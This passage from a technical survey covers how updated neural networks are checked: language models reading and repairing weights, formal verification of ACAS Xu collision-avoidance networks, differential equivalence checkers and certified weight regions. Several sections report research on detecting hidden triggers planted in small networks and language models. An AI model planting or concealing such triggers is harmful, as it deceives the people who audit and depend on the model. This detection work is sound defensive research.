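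|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, 16 correct diagnoses | 1 to 53, median 3 | none in 14 networks; 2 and 18 in the others |
| Script that knew the broken rule | not reported | none in 12 of 18 networks; up to 5,074 in the others |
| Short fine-tuning | 378 to 431 | 0 to 2,538, median 32 |
| Longer fine-tuning | 432 or 433 | 0 to 114, median 3 |

The longer fine-tuning took about three seconds and repaired all 18 networks, including the three with triggers. It was the better method for someone who only wants the right decisions. The advantage of the small repairs is that they change only three numbers, which a physicist can read, and leave the rest of the network as it was.

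Small edits can still be unsafe, though. After its false alarm on a healthy network, Opus 5.5 changed two weights and introduced 2,018 new errors. In one trigger network, it blamed the mandible rule and changed a single weight, which left the trigger in place and introduced 1,181 new errors, all on requests that should have gone to a physicist.

Some correct repairs also failed when the researchers ran the networks with 16-bit numbers, a common way to save time and memory. Opus 5.5 had written weights as large as 20 million, but the standard 16-bit format cannot hold a number above 65,504. In two of the three mandible repairs in the main set, the score became undefined for every request. The rule escalated a request only when its score was above 0, which an undefined score is not, so every request went to automated planning, including all those that needed a physicist. A rule that allowed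 automated planning only when the score was 0 or below would have escalated every request instead, which is inconvenient but much safer.

The method also worked on four larger networks with a hidden mandible rule, two with 1,377 weights and two with 4,801. Both repairs to the largest networks failed in 16-bit arithmetic.

### Reading weights beyond four rules

The idea of having a language model read and edit weights came from *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, which Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT published in November 2026. According to Nusrat and Nusrat, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read a small network's weights and identified the game the network had learned to play. It also repaired a network that had failed every attempt to control a simulated car, by changing 6,073 of its 171,664 weights. But given two copies of a 270-million-parameter language model, it could not tell from the weights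 which one had been trained to agree with its user. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* that it could tell once it could inspect the models' attention patterns, which show how a model relates the words of a particular text to each other.

In the report's best-known result, Astra changed 0.016% of the weights of a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Astra again did more than read. As IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」* explains, it could write code and run the model in up to 50 rounds of trials. The edit made the model less likely to repeat the same text until the answer reached its length limit. Another small model rarely repeated text this way, and editing raised its score from 6.8% to 7.7% at best.

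In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the game experiment. Astra and Opus 5.5 each named the right game 12 times out of 12, but did no better than chance after the researchers shuffled the weights. Much of the information came from the first layer, where each weight belongs to a known square of the game board and a known kind of object. A person can see where the objects appear from a simple heat map of those weights.

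Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three games of their own. Astra identified the layout of the boards but missed most of the rules. In a game of Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes and named the game, but reported that the player collected moles by stepping on them. The player actually had to stand still to hit them. An auditor of a safety-critical device would need to catch this sort of detail.

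The same researchers tested whether Astra could find tampering in language models with 190 million parameters. They gave it the weights of a clean model and of one with a hidden trigger, a keyword that made the model write gibberish. When the poisoned examples were part of training from the start, Astra identified the tampered model in 10 of 10 runs. When the researchers added the trigger afterwards by fine-tuning, which is closer to how an update might go wrong, it was right in 7 of 10. Guessing could easily produce that result. Astra never found the keyword or described what the trigger did.

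Ahmed found that an AI model can seem to understand a network when it is relying on familiar conventions. He gave Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. On networks trained with CIFAR-10, a well-known set of small photographs, it correctly separated the outputs for vehicles from those for animals. When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, it still found the two groups, but it misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted because it relied on the usual order. It also mistook a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy for one that recognised animals.

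Training a language model specifically to read weights may help. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions about toy transformers with about 2,000 parameters each. The model's training included harmless oddities, such as units that never switch on, but no hidden triggers. The researchers then tested it on 50 clean networks and 50 with triggers, measuring how often it rated a randomly chosen network with a trigger as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. On this measure, chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.93 on a standard kind of trigger and 0.81 on a mixture of four kinds.

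Weight statistics again worked best on the faults they suited. In the mixed test, one handmade statistic scored 0.93 on the standard trigger but 0.45 on a fainter version, while the trained model scored 0.89 and 0.77. The trained model's false alarms would be a problem in practice. At a setting that caught 94% of the standard triggers, it flagged 20% of clean networks. If one network in 100 had a trigger, only about one alarm in 22 would be real.

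### Recognition or calculation

A language model that gives the right answer about a network may have worked out what the network computes or recognised a pattern that usually goes with that answer. One check is to permute and rescale the network's units in ways that change its weights but not its function, and see whether the answer changes. The statistics program that Cha and colleagues trained failed this check badly.

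Cha and colleagues also tried such edits on two language models, Astra and Sol, which had to name the shape encoded in each of 60 networks. Each model answered three times for each version of the weights. Astra's accuracy fell from 88.3% to 81.1%, and Sol's from 86.7% to 79.4%. But even with identical weights, Astra's answers differed in 13.3% of pairs of runs, and Sol's in 16.7%. A test that allowed for this variation did not establish that the edits had changed either model's answers. The edits therefore affected the language models far less than the statistics program, though they may still have reduced the models' accuracy.

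The two calculations in the radiotherapy study should differ in the same way. Rescaling a unit multiplies w and b by the same number, so its switch-on point −10b/w does not change. But rescaling does change the size of the weights leaving an input, and a few heavily rescaled units could dominate the comparison between rules.

Even a reader that passes this check may be relying on a pattern that survives the edits. *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?* proposes the opposite kind of edit, which changes the function but keeps many statistics of the weights the same. It reorders the outgoing weights of the last hidden layer and leaves everything else alone. In the alarm from the first section, units A and B have outgoing weights of 1 and −1. Swapping only those two numbers gives

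y = relu(x − 3) − relu(x − 2),

which is −1 for every reading from 3 upwards, so the alarm never sounds. Each layer still holds exactly the same numbers. A reader that relies on statistics of single layers would describe the old alarm, while one that does the calculation would notice that the new one is silent.

The test is informative only if such statistics predict the right answer before the rewiring, since otherwise there is no shortcut to detect. None of the ordinary sets of networks in the paper met all the conditions for a fair test, so the researchers built 24 small networks in which a shortcut gave the right answer for about 95% of inputs before the rewiring. They gave the rewired weights to Qwen3.8-27B, a language model whose weights are public. On inputs where the rewiring changed the answer, the model gave the new answer 90.6% of the time and the old one 1.0% of the time. On 24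 fresh networks, in an experiment the researchers had registered in advance, the figures were 87.5% and 0%.

So this model did follow the function, at least on networks with four inputs and eight hidden units. It wrote out long calculations to do so, using about 25,000 tokens (word fragments) per question. When the researchers turned its reasoning off, it did no better with the weights than without them.

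Calculation of this kind gets harder as networks grow. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested Astra on networks that predict deaths after a type of brain haemorrhage, using simulated patients. They had planted a relationship in most of the networks, such as a risk that starts to rise when a laboratory value passes a threshold. Without tools, Astra found the relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights, but in only four of six runs on networks with 3,457. When it could run code, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights.

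In 18 of the runs with code, including six on networks with no planted relationship, Astra could see only the network's predictions. Its results were as good as when it could see the weights. Being able to calculate and query the network mattered in these experiments, but seeing the weights gave no measurable benefit.

### With a written protocol and without one

When a protocol can be written as code, as in the radiotherapy case, testing the network against that code is faster and more reliable than reading its weights. Formal verification would probably be better still for networks of that size, because a proof covers every possible request. Reading the weights adds a small repair that people can inspect and an account of which units implement each rule, although Nusrat and Nusrat did not check those accounts. The repaired network then needs to go through the full set of tests again, using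 the same arithmetic as the device.

Without a protocol, fine-tuning has no exact labels and tests have no complete answer key, so an auditor that could notice something odd would be more valuable. Liu and Yang tried this with a network trained on records they had biased by lowering the risk of death for women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home and nobody recorded the deaths. They asked Astra to find groups whose predicted risk was out of line with their other characteristics, without telling it what the risk should be.

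Astra found the group in two of three runs from the weights alone, once it was instructed to make its own assumptions about anything the task left unspecified. When it could run code, it found the group in all six runs, including three in which it had only the predictions. A short script that searched the predictions found the group in less than a second, but put the age boundary at 70. The people who wrote the script already knew the form of the fault, while Astra had to design its own search.

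An unexpected relationship is not necessarily a fault, however. When Astra could run code, it listed between three and eight unexpected relationships per run in networks where none had been planted. These were real but small quirks. Someone with medical knowledge would have to decide which of them matter, then check those against patient data. An empty list would not rule out a fault either, since an attacker can build hidden triggers that no efficient inspection of the weights will reveal.

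## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks compared before and after pruning

Collision avoidance suits formal proof better than medical imaging does, because the inputs are a handful of measurements instead of thousands of pixels and engineers can state some of the requirements numerically. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, has become a standard test case for programs that verify neural networks and for those that compare a network with a changed version.

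ACAS Xu tracks a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees a second and a strong turn is 3 degrees a second.

### From a lookup table to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS Xu originally computed all its advice in advance. They described an encounter by seven quantities: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. For each point on a grid of these quantities, they computed a score for every advisory and stored it in a table. Even after they removed some of the grid points, the table held 600 million numbers and took up more than 2 gigabytes. That is too much for the computers already certified for aircraft, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

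Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a 2.4-megabyte network to reproduce the table. The network's advisory differed from the table's at 2.02% of the grid points. Because the network took about 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory, the researchers tried pruning it. They removed 2% of the connections at a time, starting with those that had the smallest weights, and retrained the network after each step. Removing 40% of the connections changed the advice only slightly. Removing 60% doubled the share of grid points with a different advisory, and removing 80% changed the advice drastically.

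The researchers describe these changes as "sporadic and global". A weight in an early layer affects every later layer, so removing that weight can alter the advice in any kind of encounter. A maker therefore cannot limit retesting after pruning to a particular group of encounters.

Pruning would not have saved enough time, so Julian and colleagues replaced the large network with 45 small ones. Each small network handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and takes the other five quantities as inputs. Together they run slightly faster than the table. Most later studies use versions with six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units each. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

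### What the Reluplex verifier found

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten requirements on these networks. Their program, also called Reluplex, searches for an input that breaks a requirement. It treats each ReLU unit's input and output as separate variables, then looks for values that satisfy the equations imposed by the weights, the limits of the input region, and the negation of the requirement all at once.

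Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear equations and inequalities. It lets some pairs of variables break the ReLU rule at first, then repairs them. If a pair needs repeated repair, the program splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit at zero and the other with it active. If every case ends in a contradiction, no input can break the requirement. With 300 units there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, but splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough.

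| Requirement | Checks | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the clear-of-conflict score stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| In similar conditions, clear of conflict is never the worst-scoring advisory | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises clear of conflict (two versions) | 84 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
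| Six requirements for single networks, such as "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The 35 refutations in the second row turned out to be harmless. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues decided this was acceptable, so the error was in the requirement rather than the networks.

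The refutation in the last row was a real fault. When the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", one network should advise either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again. Reluplex found an input for which the network advised neither and disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy of this kind, and the researchers planned to remove it by retraining the network.

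Retraining would create a new problem, because a proof holds only for the weights it was made for. The checks that finished took about ten days of computing time in total. Later verifiers are much faster, but a maker who corrects one fault still has to show that the new weights meet all the other requirements. (Reluplex also calculates with rounded numbers, so rounding errors could in principle make one of its proofs wrong.)

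### Two kinds of equivalence

A maker could instead try to prove that the new network is equivalent to the old one, either in its scores or in its advisories. Numerical equivalence, or ε-equivalence, means that for every input x in a region and every output i,

|newᵢ(x) − oldᵢ(x)| ≤ ε,

where ε is the tolerance. Same-class equivalence, or Top-1 equivalence, concerns only the class chosen, which here is the advisory.

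A small numerical difference can change the advisory. Suppose the old network scores "clear of conflict" at 0.02 and "weak left" at 0.04, so it advises "clear of conflict", which has the lower score. The new network scores them at 0.05 and 0.01. Each score has moved by only 0.03, but the advisory is now "weak left". The networks' scores lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and most comparisons allow a tolerance of 0.05, or 5% of that range.

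Numerical equivalence within a tolerance ε guarantees the same advisory when the best score leads by more than 2ε, because each score can move by at most ε. With a tolerance of 0.05, a lead of more than 0.1 is enough. However, Julian and colleagues found that the two best advisories have similar scores at many points in the table.

Neither kind of equivalence guarantees that the new network is safe, because a fault in the old version, like the one Reluplex found, can remain in the new one.

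### Tracking the difference through the layers

The obvious way to compare two networks is to bound the outputs of each and subtract. This works badly, as two networks with one unit each can show. The old one computes relu(x), the new one computes relu(0.9x), and x lies between −1 and 1. The old output is between 0 and 1, and the new output is between 0 and 0.9. Subtracting the new range from the old one gives

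[0 − 0.9, 1 − 0] = [−0.9, 1].

Like the interval bounds on the alarm, this range is too wide because it treats the two outputs as independent, even though both networks receive the same x.

Differential verification takes the shared input into account by following the difference itself. Before the ReLU, the difference is x − 0.9x = 0.1x, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so afterwards the difference is still at most 0.1 in size. (The exact range is 0 to 0.1, because both outputs are zero when x is negative.)

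The next layer multiplies these outputs by further weights. Call the old output h and the new one h′, and suppose the old network multiplies by w = 2 and the new one by w′ = 2.1. The difference becomes

w·h − w′·h′ = w′·(h − h′) + (w − w′)·h.

The first term is the difference so far, scaled by the new weight, and the second is the difference this layer adds. With h − h′ between −0.1 and 0.1 and h between 0 and 1, the result lies between −0.31 and 0.21. This bound is looser than the true range of 0 to 0.11, but tighter than the −1.89 to 2 that separate bounds would give. A program can repeat this step for every unit in every layer.

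*ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) was the first program to bound the difference between two networks' outputs by repeated refinement. If the final bound is too loose, ReluDiff tests some inputs for a counterexample. If it finds none, it cuts the input region in two and bounds each half separately. To decide where to cut, it looks for the input variable that most affects the difference between the networks, which may not be the one that most affects their outputs.

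The researchers also tested whether verifiers designed for single networks could prove that a network is equivalent to a copy of itself, which should be trivial. One of them, ReluVal, ran for several hours without finding an answer, and another, DeepPoly, could not prove it however long it ran. ReluDiff proved it in less than a second.

ReluDiff loses accuracy at units that are active for some inputs in the region and at zero for others. At many of these units it replaces the formula for the difference with fixed upper and lower limits, losing the information about how the difference depends on the input. Paulsen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, use sloping limits that keep part of this dependence. Their program can also represent the difference at such a unit with a new variable, which cancels in later layers where it appears with opposite signs. They demonstrated these steps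 by comparing a tiny network, with two inputs between −2 and 2, to a copy whose weights they had rounded to whole numbers.

| Method | Bounds on the difference in output |
|---|---|
| Separate bounds, then subtraction | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| NeuroDiff, sloping limits only | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| NeuroDiff, sloping limits and named differences | −1.65 to 1.18 |

VeryDiff, the program that Teuber and colleagues built, represents ranges differently, writing every value in both networks as a fixed number plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. A set of values written this way is called a zonotope. In the example above, the input x is one such unknown, e. The old unit receives e and the new one receives 0.9e, so the difference is 0.1e.

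VeryDiff carries three zonotopes through the layers together, one for each network and one for the difference, which starts at zero. Multiplying by weights and adding biases loses no accuracy. At a ReLU, each of the two paired units is always at zero, always active, or sometimes either, which makes nine combinations. VeryDiff can write the new difference without adding an unknown in six of these, and adds one to cover the error in the other three. At the last layer, it checks whether the difference stays within the tolerance. If not, it looks for a counterexample and splits the region.

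All three programs pair units by their position in the network, so they suit only some kinds of update. If a maker swapped units A and B of the alarm from the first section, its behaviour would not change, but each program would compare A with B and find large differences. The same would happen with a network retrained from fresh random weights. Pruning, rounding and light fine-tuning mostly leave each unit in its old role. In tests by Teuber and colleagues on networks that classify grains of rice, tracking the difference typically made proofs more than 100 times faster when the weights of the two versions differed by less than 20 in total. The advantage shrank as the difference in weights grew.

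### Results on rounded and pruned aircraft networks

Paulsen and colleagues first tested ReluDiff on aircraft networks whose weights they had shortened from 32 bits to 16. They used the input regions from the Reluplex requirements and similar ones, with a tolerance of 0.05 and a limit of 30 minutes per task. ReluDiff proved equivalence in 123 of 142 tasks, ReluVal in 69 and DeepPoly in 8. On one group of 42 tasks, ReluDiff finished in under a minute, while ReluVal took more than six hours and left eight unsolved.

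NeuroDiff later proved equivalence in every one of these tasks. When Paulsen and colleagues tightened the tolerance to 0.01, it still proved equivalence in 41 of the 45 tasks for distant, slower intruders, compared with 15 for an improved version of ReluDiff. Shortening the weights to 16 bits therefore changes these networks very little, at least in the regions tested.

Pruning changes the aircraft networks much more. Teuber and colleagues took 306 tasks from earlier researchers, who had removed between 5% and 30% of the units from the 45 networks. The tolerance was again 0.05, and each program had two minutes per task.

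| Program | Equivalence proved | Counterexample found | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 3 |
| VeryDiff without tracking the difference | 149 | 152 | 5 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 35 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 87 |

In half of the tasks, pruning changed a score by more than the tolerance for some input. The true share is higher, because the researchers left out tasks in which the input at the centre of the region was a counterexample. A manufacturer who assumed that these networks behaved the same after pruning would often be wrong.

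α,β-CROWN, a general verifier, was the fastest in the field's 2024 annual competition, but Teuber and colleagues ran it on a single processor core, without the graphics hardware it can use, so the comparison between programs needs some care. More importantly, the table's second row shows that tracking the difference gained VeryDiff only one proof and one counterexample on the aircraft networks, so most of its lead must come from other parts of the program. These networks have only five inputs, and after a few cuts the regions are probably small enough for bounding each network separately to work well.

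The benefit of tracking is much clearer on networks with many inputs. For pruned networks that read handwritten digits from 784-pixel images, VeryDiff proved equivalence 352 times with tracking and 23 times without it.

### Why same-class equivalence needs a margin

Someone who relies on a classifier cares more about its answers than its scores, so same-class equivalence seems the better requirement. But Teuber and colleagues found that tracking the difference between the two networks did not help prove same-class equivalence. On one set of digit networks, VeryDiff proved 885 cases with tracking and 895 without it, because the extra calculation took time.

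Suppose the highest score wins, and let m be the old network's lead, the score of its chosen class minus that of some rival. If the update can reduce this lead by at most d, the new network's lead is at least m − d. Same-class equivalence must hold for every input, including those where the old network barely preferred its choice. There m is close to zero, so the guaranteed lead is close to −d. However small d is, the bound does not rule out a switch to the rival.

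Teuber and colleagues therefore require the two networks to agree only where the old one is confident. Many classifiers turn their scores zᵢ into confidences that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

confidenceᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

If the confidence in class i is at least δ, where δ is 0.5 or more, then its score leads every rival's score by at least

t = ln(δ / (1 − δ)).

This follows because the other classes share a confidence of at most 1 − δ, so none of them can exceed that. A confidence of 90% means a lead of at least ln 9, or about 2.2, and 99% means a lead of at least about 4.6. If a bound on the difference between the two networks shows that the update can't reduce the lead by as much as t, the new network must choose the same class.

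The check is slightly too strict for networks with more than two classes. It covers every input with a confidence of at least δ, but also some with less, because the top class can lead every other class by t and still have a confidence below δ. With five classes and a threshold of 90%, it covers some inputs with a confidence as low as 69%. A proof is still valid, but a counterexample may have a confidence below the threshold.

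The researchers also tried this on networks that sort sprays of particles, called jets, into five classes for CERN's Large Hadron Collider. They pruned 10% to 50% of the units, trained the networks a little more, and set 1,600 tasks with confidence thresholds from 50% to 99.99999%. VeryDiff proved 77 and α,β-CROWN proved 18. As with the aircraft networks, tracking the difference explains only a small part of this lead, since VeryDiff proved 73 without it. Tracking did help at the more useful thresholds. For one lightly pruned network, VeryDiff took 300 seconds to prove agreement wherever the original was at least 90% confident. Without tracking, it had covered only 19% of the input region when it reached the ten-minute limit.

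In 1,427 of the 1,600 tasks, Teuber and colleagues found an input on which the original network was confident and the pruned one chose another class. The regions were simple boxes around the average input, so some of these inputs may never occur in a real experiment. Even so, pruned networks seem to rarely agree with the original over a large region.

A confidence threshold also makes the guarantee depend on the old network. If the old network is confident and wrong, the new one has to repeat the mistake, and if it is rarely confident, the guarantee covers very little. The aircraft networks produce scores that are not confidences, so a maker would have to choose a minimum gap between the two best scores instead. The guarantee would then leave out encounters in which the top two advisories score almost the same, and in some of these the choice between them could matter a great deal.

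### Reusing an earlier proof

An equivalence proof can also save a maker from repeating other proofs. For example, the first Reluplex requirement is that the clear-of-conflict score stays below a threshold when the intruder is distant and slow. If, for such intruders, the old network's score is always at least 0.06 below the threshold and the new network's score differs from it by at most 0.05, the new network also meets the requirement.

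One requirement is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead. For this to remain true after an update, some other advisory in the old network would always have to beat "clear of conflict" by more than 0.1, because both scores can change. When the maker verifies the old network, it therefore has to prove that this margin holds, not only that the requirement is met. The margin limits how large later updates can be.

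A maker can also reuse the way the verifier divided up the problem. If the weights have changed only slightly, the same divisions will probably work again, so the verifier can start from them instead of from the whole region. It still has to prove every case for the new weights. IVAN, a verifier from 2023, does this and drops the divisions that helped little. MUC-G4, from 2025, identifies the constraints that made the old proof work and uses them to guide the proof for a pruned or quantised network.

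Some of the facts a verifier derives hold only for the old weights. Solvers often record conflicts, which are combinations of unit states that cannot occur together, so that they can skip them later. In the original alarm, unit A computes relu(x − 2) and unit B computes relu(x − 3), so B can never be active while A is at zero. If an update changes A's bias from −2 to −4, B is active while A is at zero at a reading of 4, where the alarm is now silent. A verifier that kept the old conflict would skip that reading, so it has to discard such conflicts after an update or prove them again.

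### Why comparing networks can take so long

In the worst case, comparing two networks is as hard as verifying one. For example, proving that a network's output never exceeds 0.05 in magnitude is the same as proving that the network is equivalent, within 0.05, to one that always outputs zero. A method that compared any two networks quickly would therefore also verify such requirements quickly.

Katz and colleagues proved that finding an input that breaks a requirement is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Other researchers then proved the same for finding an input on which two networks' outputs differ by more than a tolerance, and Teuber and colleagues proved it for finding an input that the networks classify differently. Anyone can confirm a reported disagreement by running both networks on the input, but proving that there is none requires ruling out every input. Adding a confidence threshold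 doesn't make the worst case easier.

The aircraft networks are easier to check than the worst case would imply. VeryDiff settled 303 of the 306 pruning tasks within two minutes each. But these networks are small, and the proofs cover only chosen regions of inputs. Larger networks usually require smaller regions. For a digit classifier with 4,096 hidden units, Paulsen and colleagues could still prove equivalence when each pixel varied by up to 6 of its 255 brightness levels around a given image, but this range covers only a tiny part of the images the network might receive.

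### From matching networks to matching flights

Even a proof covering all possible inputs would not guarantee that two aircraft flew the same way, because the rest of the device changes the network's scores before choosing an advisory.

Two networks that are same-class equivalent, meaning that they choose the same advisory in each state, can still lead ACAS Xu to issue different advisories. ACAS Xu cannot measure an encounter exactly, so it averages the scores over several possible states, weighting each by its likelihood. Suppose there are two equally likely states and, as in the version that Julian and colleagues describe, the system picks the advisory with the highest score. The old network scores a left turn at 10 and a right turn at 0 in the first state, and scores them at 0 and 4 in the second. The averages are 5 and 2, so the aircraft turns left. If the new network differs only in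 scoring the left turn in the first state at 1 instead of 10, the averages become 0.5 and 2, and the aircraft turns right. Both networks still score the left turn higher in the first state and the right turn higher in the second, so they are same-class equivalent.

Numerical equivalence is more useful here because if no score changes by more than ε in any state, no average changes by more than ε.

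The device also adjusts the scores according to the previous advisory. After a strong turn, for example, it makes "clear of conflict" and weak turns less attractive, so that it does not end the alert too early. Julian and colleagues had trained their networks in a way that tended to widen the gap between the best advisory and the others. The networks' advisories closely matched the table's before the adjustment, but the adjustment changed the networks' advice less than the table's. The researchers solved this problem by training the networks to match the advice that the table gives after the adjustment.

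Each advisory also turns the aircraft, which changes the measurements a second later, and determines which of the 45 networks the device uses then. One different advisory can therefore lead to a different series of inputs, and a proof about single inputs does not show whether the two flight paths will diverge or come back together.

Julian and colleagues used simulated encounters to measure the overall effect. Their first large network disagreed with the table at about one grid point in 50, but it had fewer near mid-air collisions, with 127 per million encounters against 155. The researchers attribute this to the network's smooth scores, which fill the gaps between grid points better than the table does. The 45 small networks at first did worse than an updated table:

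| System | Near mid-air collisions per million encounters | Encounters with a reversed turn |
|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 147 | 2.7% |
| 45 networks, first version | 185 | 4.8% |
| 45 networks, final version | 145 | 3.1% |

The final version differs from the first in its weights and in one penalty that the device now adds to the scores outside the networks. It had about a fifth fewer near collisions than the first. Compared with the table, the final networks reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often and had slightly fewer near collisions, though the difference in near collisions could be due to chance.

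Ten million simulated encounters are enough to reveal a change of this size, but they can miss a rare failure, as can a test on stored images. Proofs about single advisories can rule out such failures within a region, but they do not cover the whole flight. Katz and colleagues hoped to cover it by combining Reluplex with an earlier method that identifies encounters in which an aircraft following a lookup table cannot collide. Such a proof would have to include the aircraft's motion as well as the weights, and the manufacturer would have to check it again after every update.

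## Updates confined to a certified region of weights

A maker can test a new version, read its weights or compare it with the old one only after producing it, and must repeat the work for the next version. The maker can instead calculate in advance how far the weights can move without breaking a requirement, and then keep every update within those limits. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) develops a general method for this, based on a locally invariant domain. This is a connected region that contains the current weights and in which every setting of the weights meets the requirement.

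Let θ be the list of weights and φ(θ, x, y) a penalty for how the network handles input x with correct answer y, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A region T is a locally invariant domain if, for every θ′ in T,

average of φ(θ′, x, y) over the population of cases ≤ δ,

where δ is the largest acceptable average. If δ is 0.1, every network in the region is at least 90% accurate. A region that holds only the current weights qualifies whenever the current network does, but it allows no updates, so the aim is to find a large region.

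### A safe range for each weight

A simpler version of the alarm has one weight, w. It sounds when w·x is at least 2.4, and it should sound at whole-number readings of 3 or more. If w is between 0.8 and 1.1, w·x is between 1.6 and 2.2 at a reading of 2 and between 2.4 and 3.3 at a reading of 3, so every weight in this range keeps the alarm correct. If retraining produces a weight of 1.3, w·x would be 2.6 at a reading of 2, and the alarm would sound too early. Projection replaces that weight with the nearest one in the certified region, 1.1. It would also reduce 1.15 to 1.1, although 1.15 is safe, because a certified region can be smaller than the full set of safe weights.

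The calculation uses interval bounds, as some verifiers do, but the inputs are fixed test cases and the weights vary. For each case, the program carries a lower and an upper bound through the layers, then assumes that the correct class gets its lowest possible score and every other class its highest. If the correct class still has the highest score, every network in the region classifies that case correctly. This takes at most four times as long as running the network normally.

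With more than one weight, the ranges have to be safe in combination. Suppose the alarm's threshold, t, can change too. (A threshold is a bias with its sign reversed, so it counts as a weight.) The alarm is correct when

2w < t ≤ 3w.

If w can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1, t must be above 2.2 and at most 2.7. Widening the range of w to 0.8 to 1.1 lowers the upper limit on t to 2.4.

A region with a separate range for each weight is a box. Boxes are easy to calculate with, but here the safe set is a slanted wedge, which a box fits badly. Doubling both of the alarm's weights, to 2 and 4.8, changes none of its decisions but puts the weights far outside the box. A zonotope, the kind of shape that VeryDiff uses, can slant and so allow weights to move together. The framework allows for zonotopes, but the experiments use boxes.

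Calculating the exact safe set is impractical for large networks. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that deciding whether a ReLU network is safe for every permitted setting of its weights is complete for the complexity class ∀ℝ, even with a single fixed input. This problem is probably harder than verifying a network with fixed weights, partly because weights in successive layers multiply each other.

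### Searching for a large region

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for a large box with a primal-dual search, which works on the quantity

size of T + λ · (δ − worst-case average error in T).

The number λ sets how heavily the objective penalises breaking the requirement. The program alternates between changing the box to increase the objective and changing λ. When the worst-case error is above δ, λ rises and the box shrinks, and when the error is below δ, λ falls and the box can grow.

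In the two-weight alarm, let w range from 1 − a to 1 + a. The range left for t is then 1 − 5a wide, so the area of the box is 2a(1 − 5a). This is largest when a is 0.1, which gives a box with w from 0.9 to 1.1 and t from 2.2 to 2.7.

This kind of search can't use accuracy directly because accuracy changes in jumps, so the program uses the probability the network gives to the correct class instead. A separate check at the end counts the cases that stay correct throughout the box, so a poor search may produce a small region but not a false certificate.

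A smaller region can be more useful than the largest one. In one search, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that left the most room to learn a second task had appeared early. The search tends to gain volume by widening the ranges of weights that hardly matter while keeping the most important weights almost fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save several boxes during the search and choose between them when an update arrives.

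An earlier paper, *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022), also confined weights to boxes. Its method starts with a large box and shrinks it until the accuracy is acceptable. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the boxes often shrank so much that they left almost no room for learning.

### Projection and repeated updates

To project onto a box, a program clamps each weight separately:

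new weight = min(max(proposed weight, lower limit), upper limit).

Projection works with any training method, because the guarantee doesn't depend on how the proposed weights were produced. The program projects the weights onto the certified region after every training step, so the next step starts from permitted weights. If it projected only the finished update, the resulting weights might perform badly on the new task.

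When a later update adds a requirement, the program computes a region for it too and keeps only the overlap. If the first requirement allows weights from 0.8 to 1.1 and the second allows 0.95 to 1.3, later updates have to stay between 0.95 and 1.1. Each new requirement can shrink the overlap but never enlarge it. A maker that has kept the old test cases can instead compute a new region around the latest weights, covering all the requirements at once.

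Such a maker could also rerun the old tests on each new version, which takes less computation than finding a region. But a region can help someone who doesn't have the test cases, such as a hospital that adapts a classifier to its own scanner. The certificate also stays valid if the maker picks the best of many candidates after seeing the results, because it covers every network in the region.

### What the guarantee cost in the experiments

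Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tried the method on four kinds of task.

| Data | First task | Later tasks | Weights that could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | One pair of digits | Four more pairs | All layers of a small network |
| CIFAR-10, photographs | An animal and a vehicle | Other such pairs | Final part of the network |
| Online comments | Hate speech in one collection | Hate speech in five others | One layer |
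| Multilingual texts | Sentiment in English | Sentiment in other languages | One layer |

The paper plots the guaranteed accuracies without giving the numbers, and describes the guarantees for the language tasks as "non-trivial". It does report how much the region limited new learning in the hardest version of the digit test, in which the network has to choose among all the digits it has been trained on so far. With an ordinary region, accuracy on the second pair of digits was only 20%. Freezing the weights that mattered most to the first pair raised it to 39% at best.

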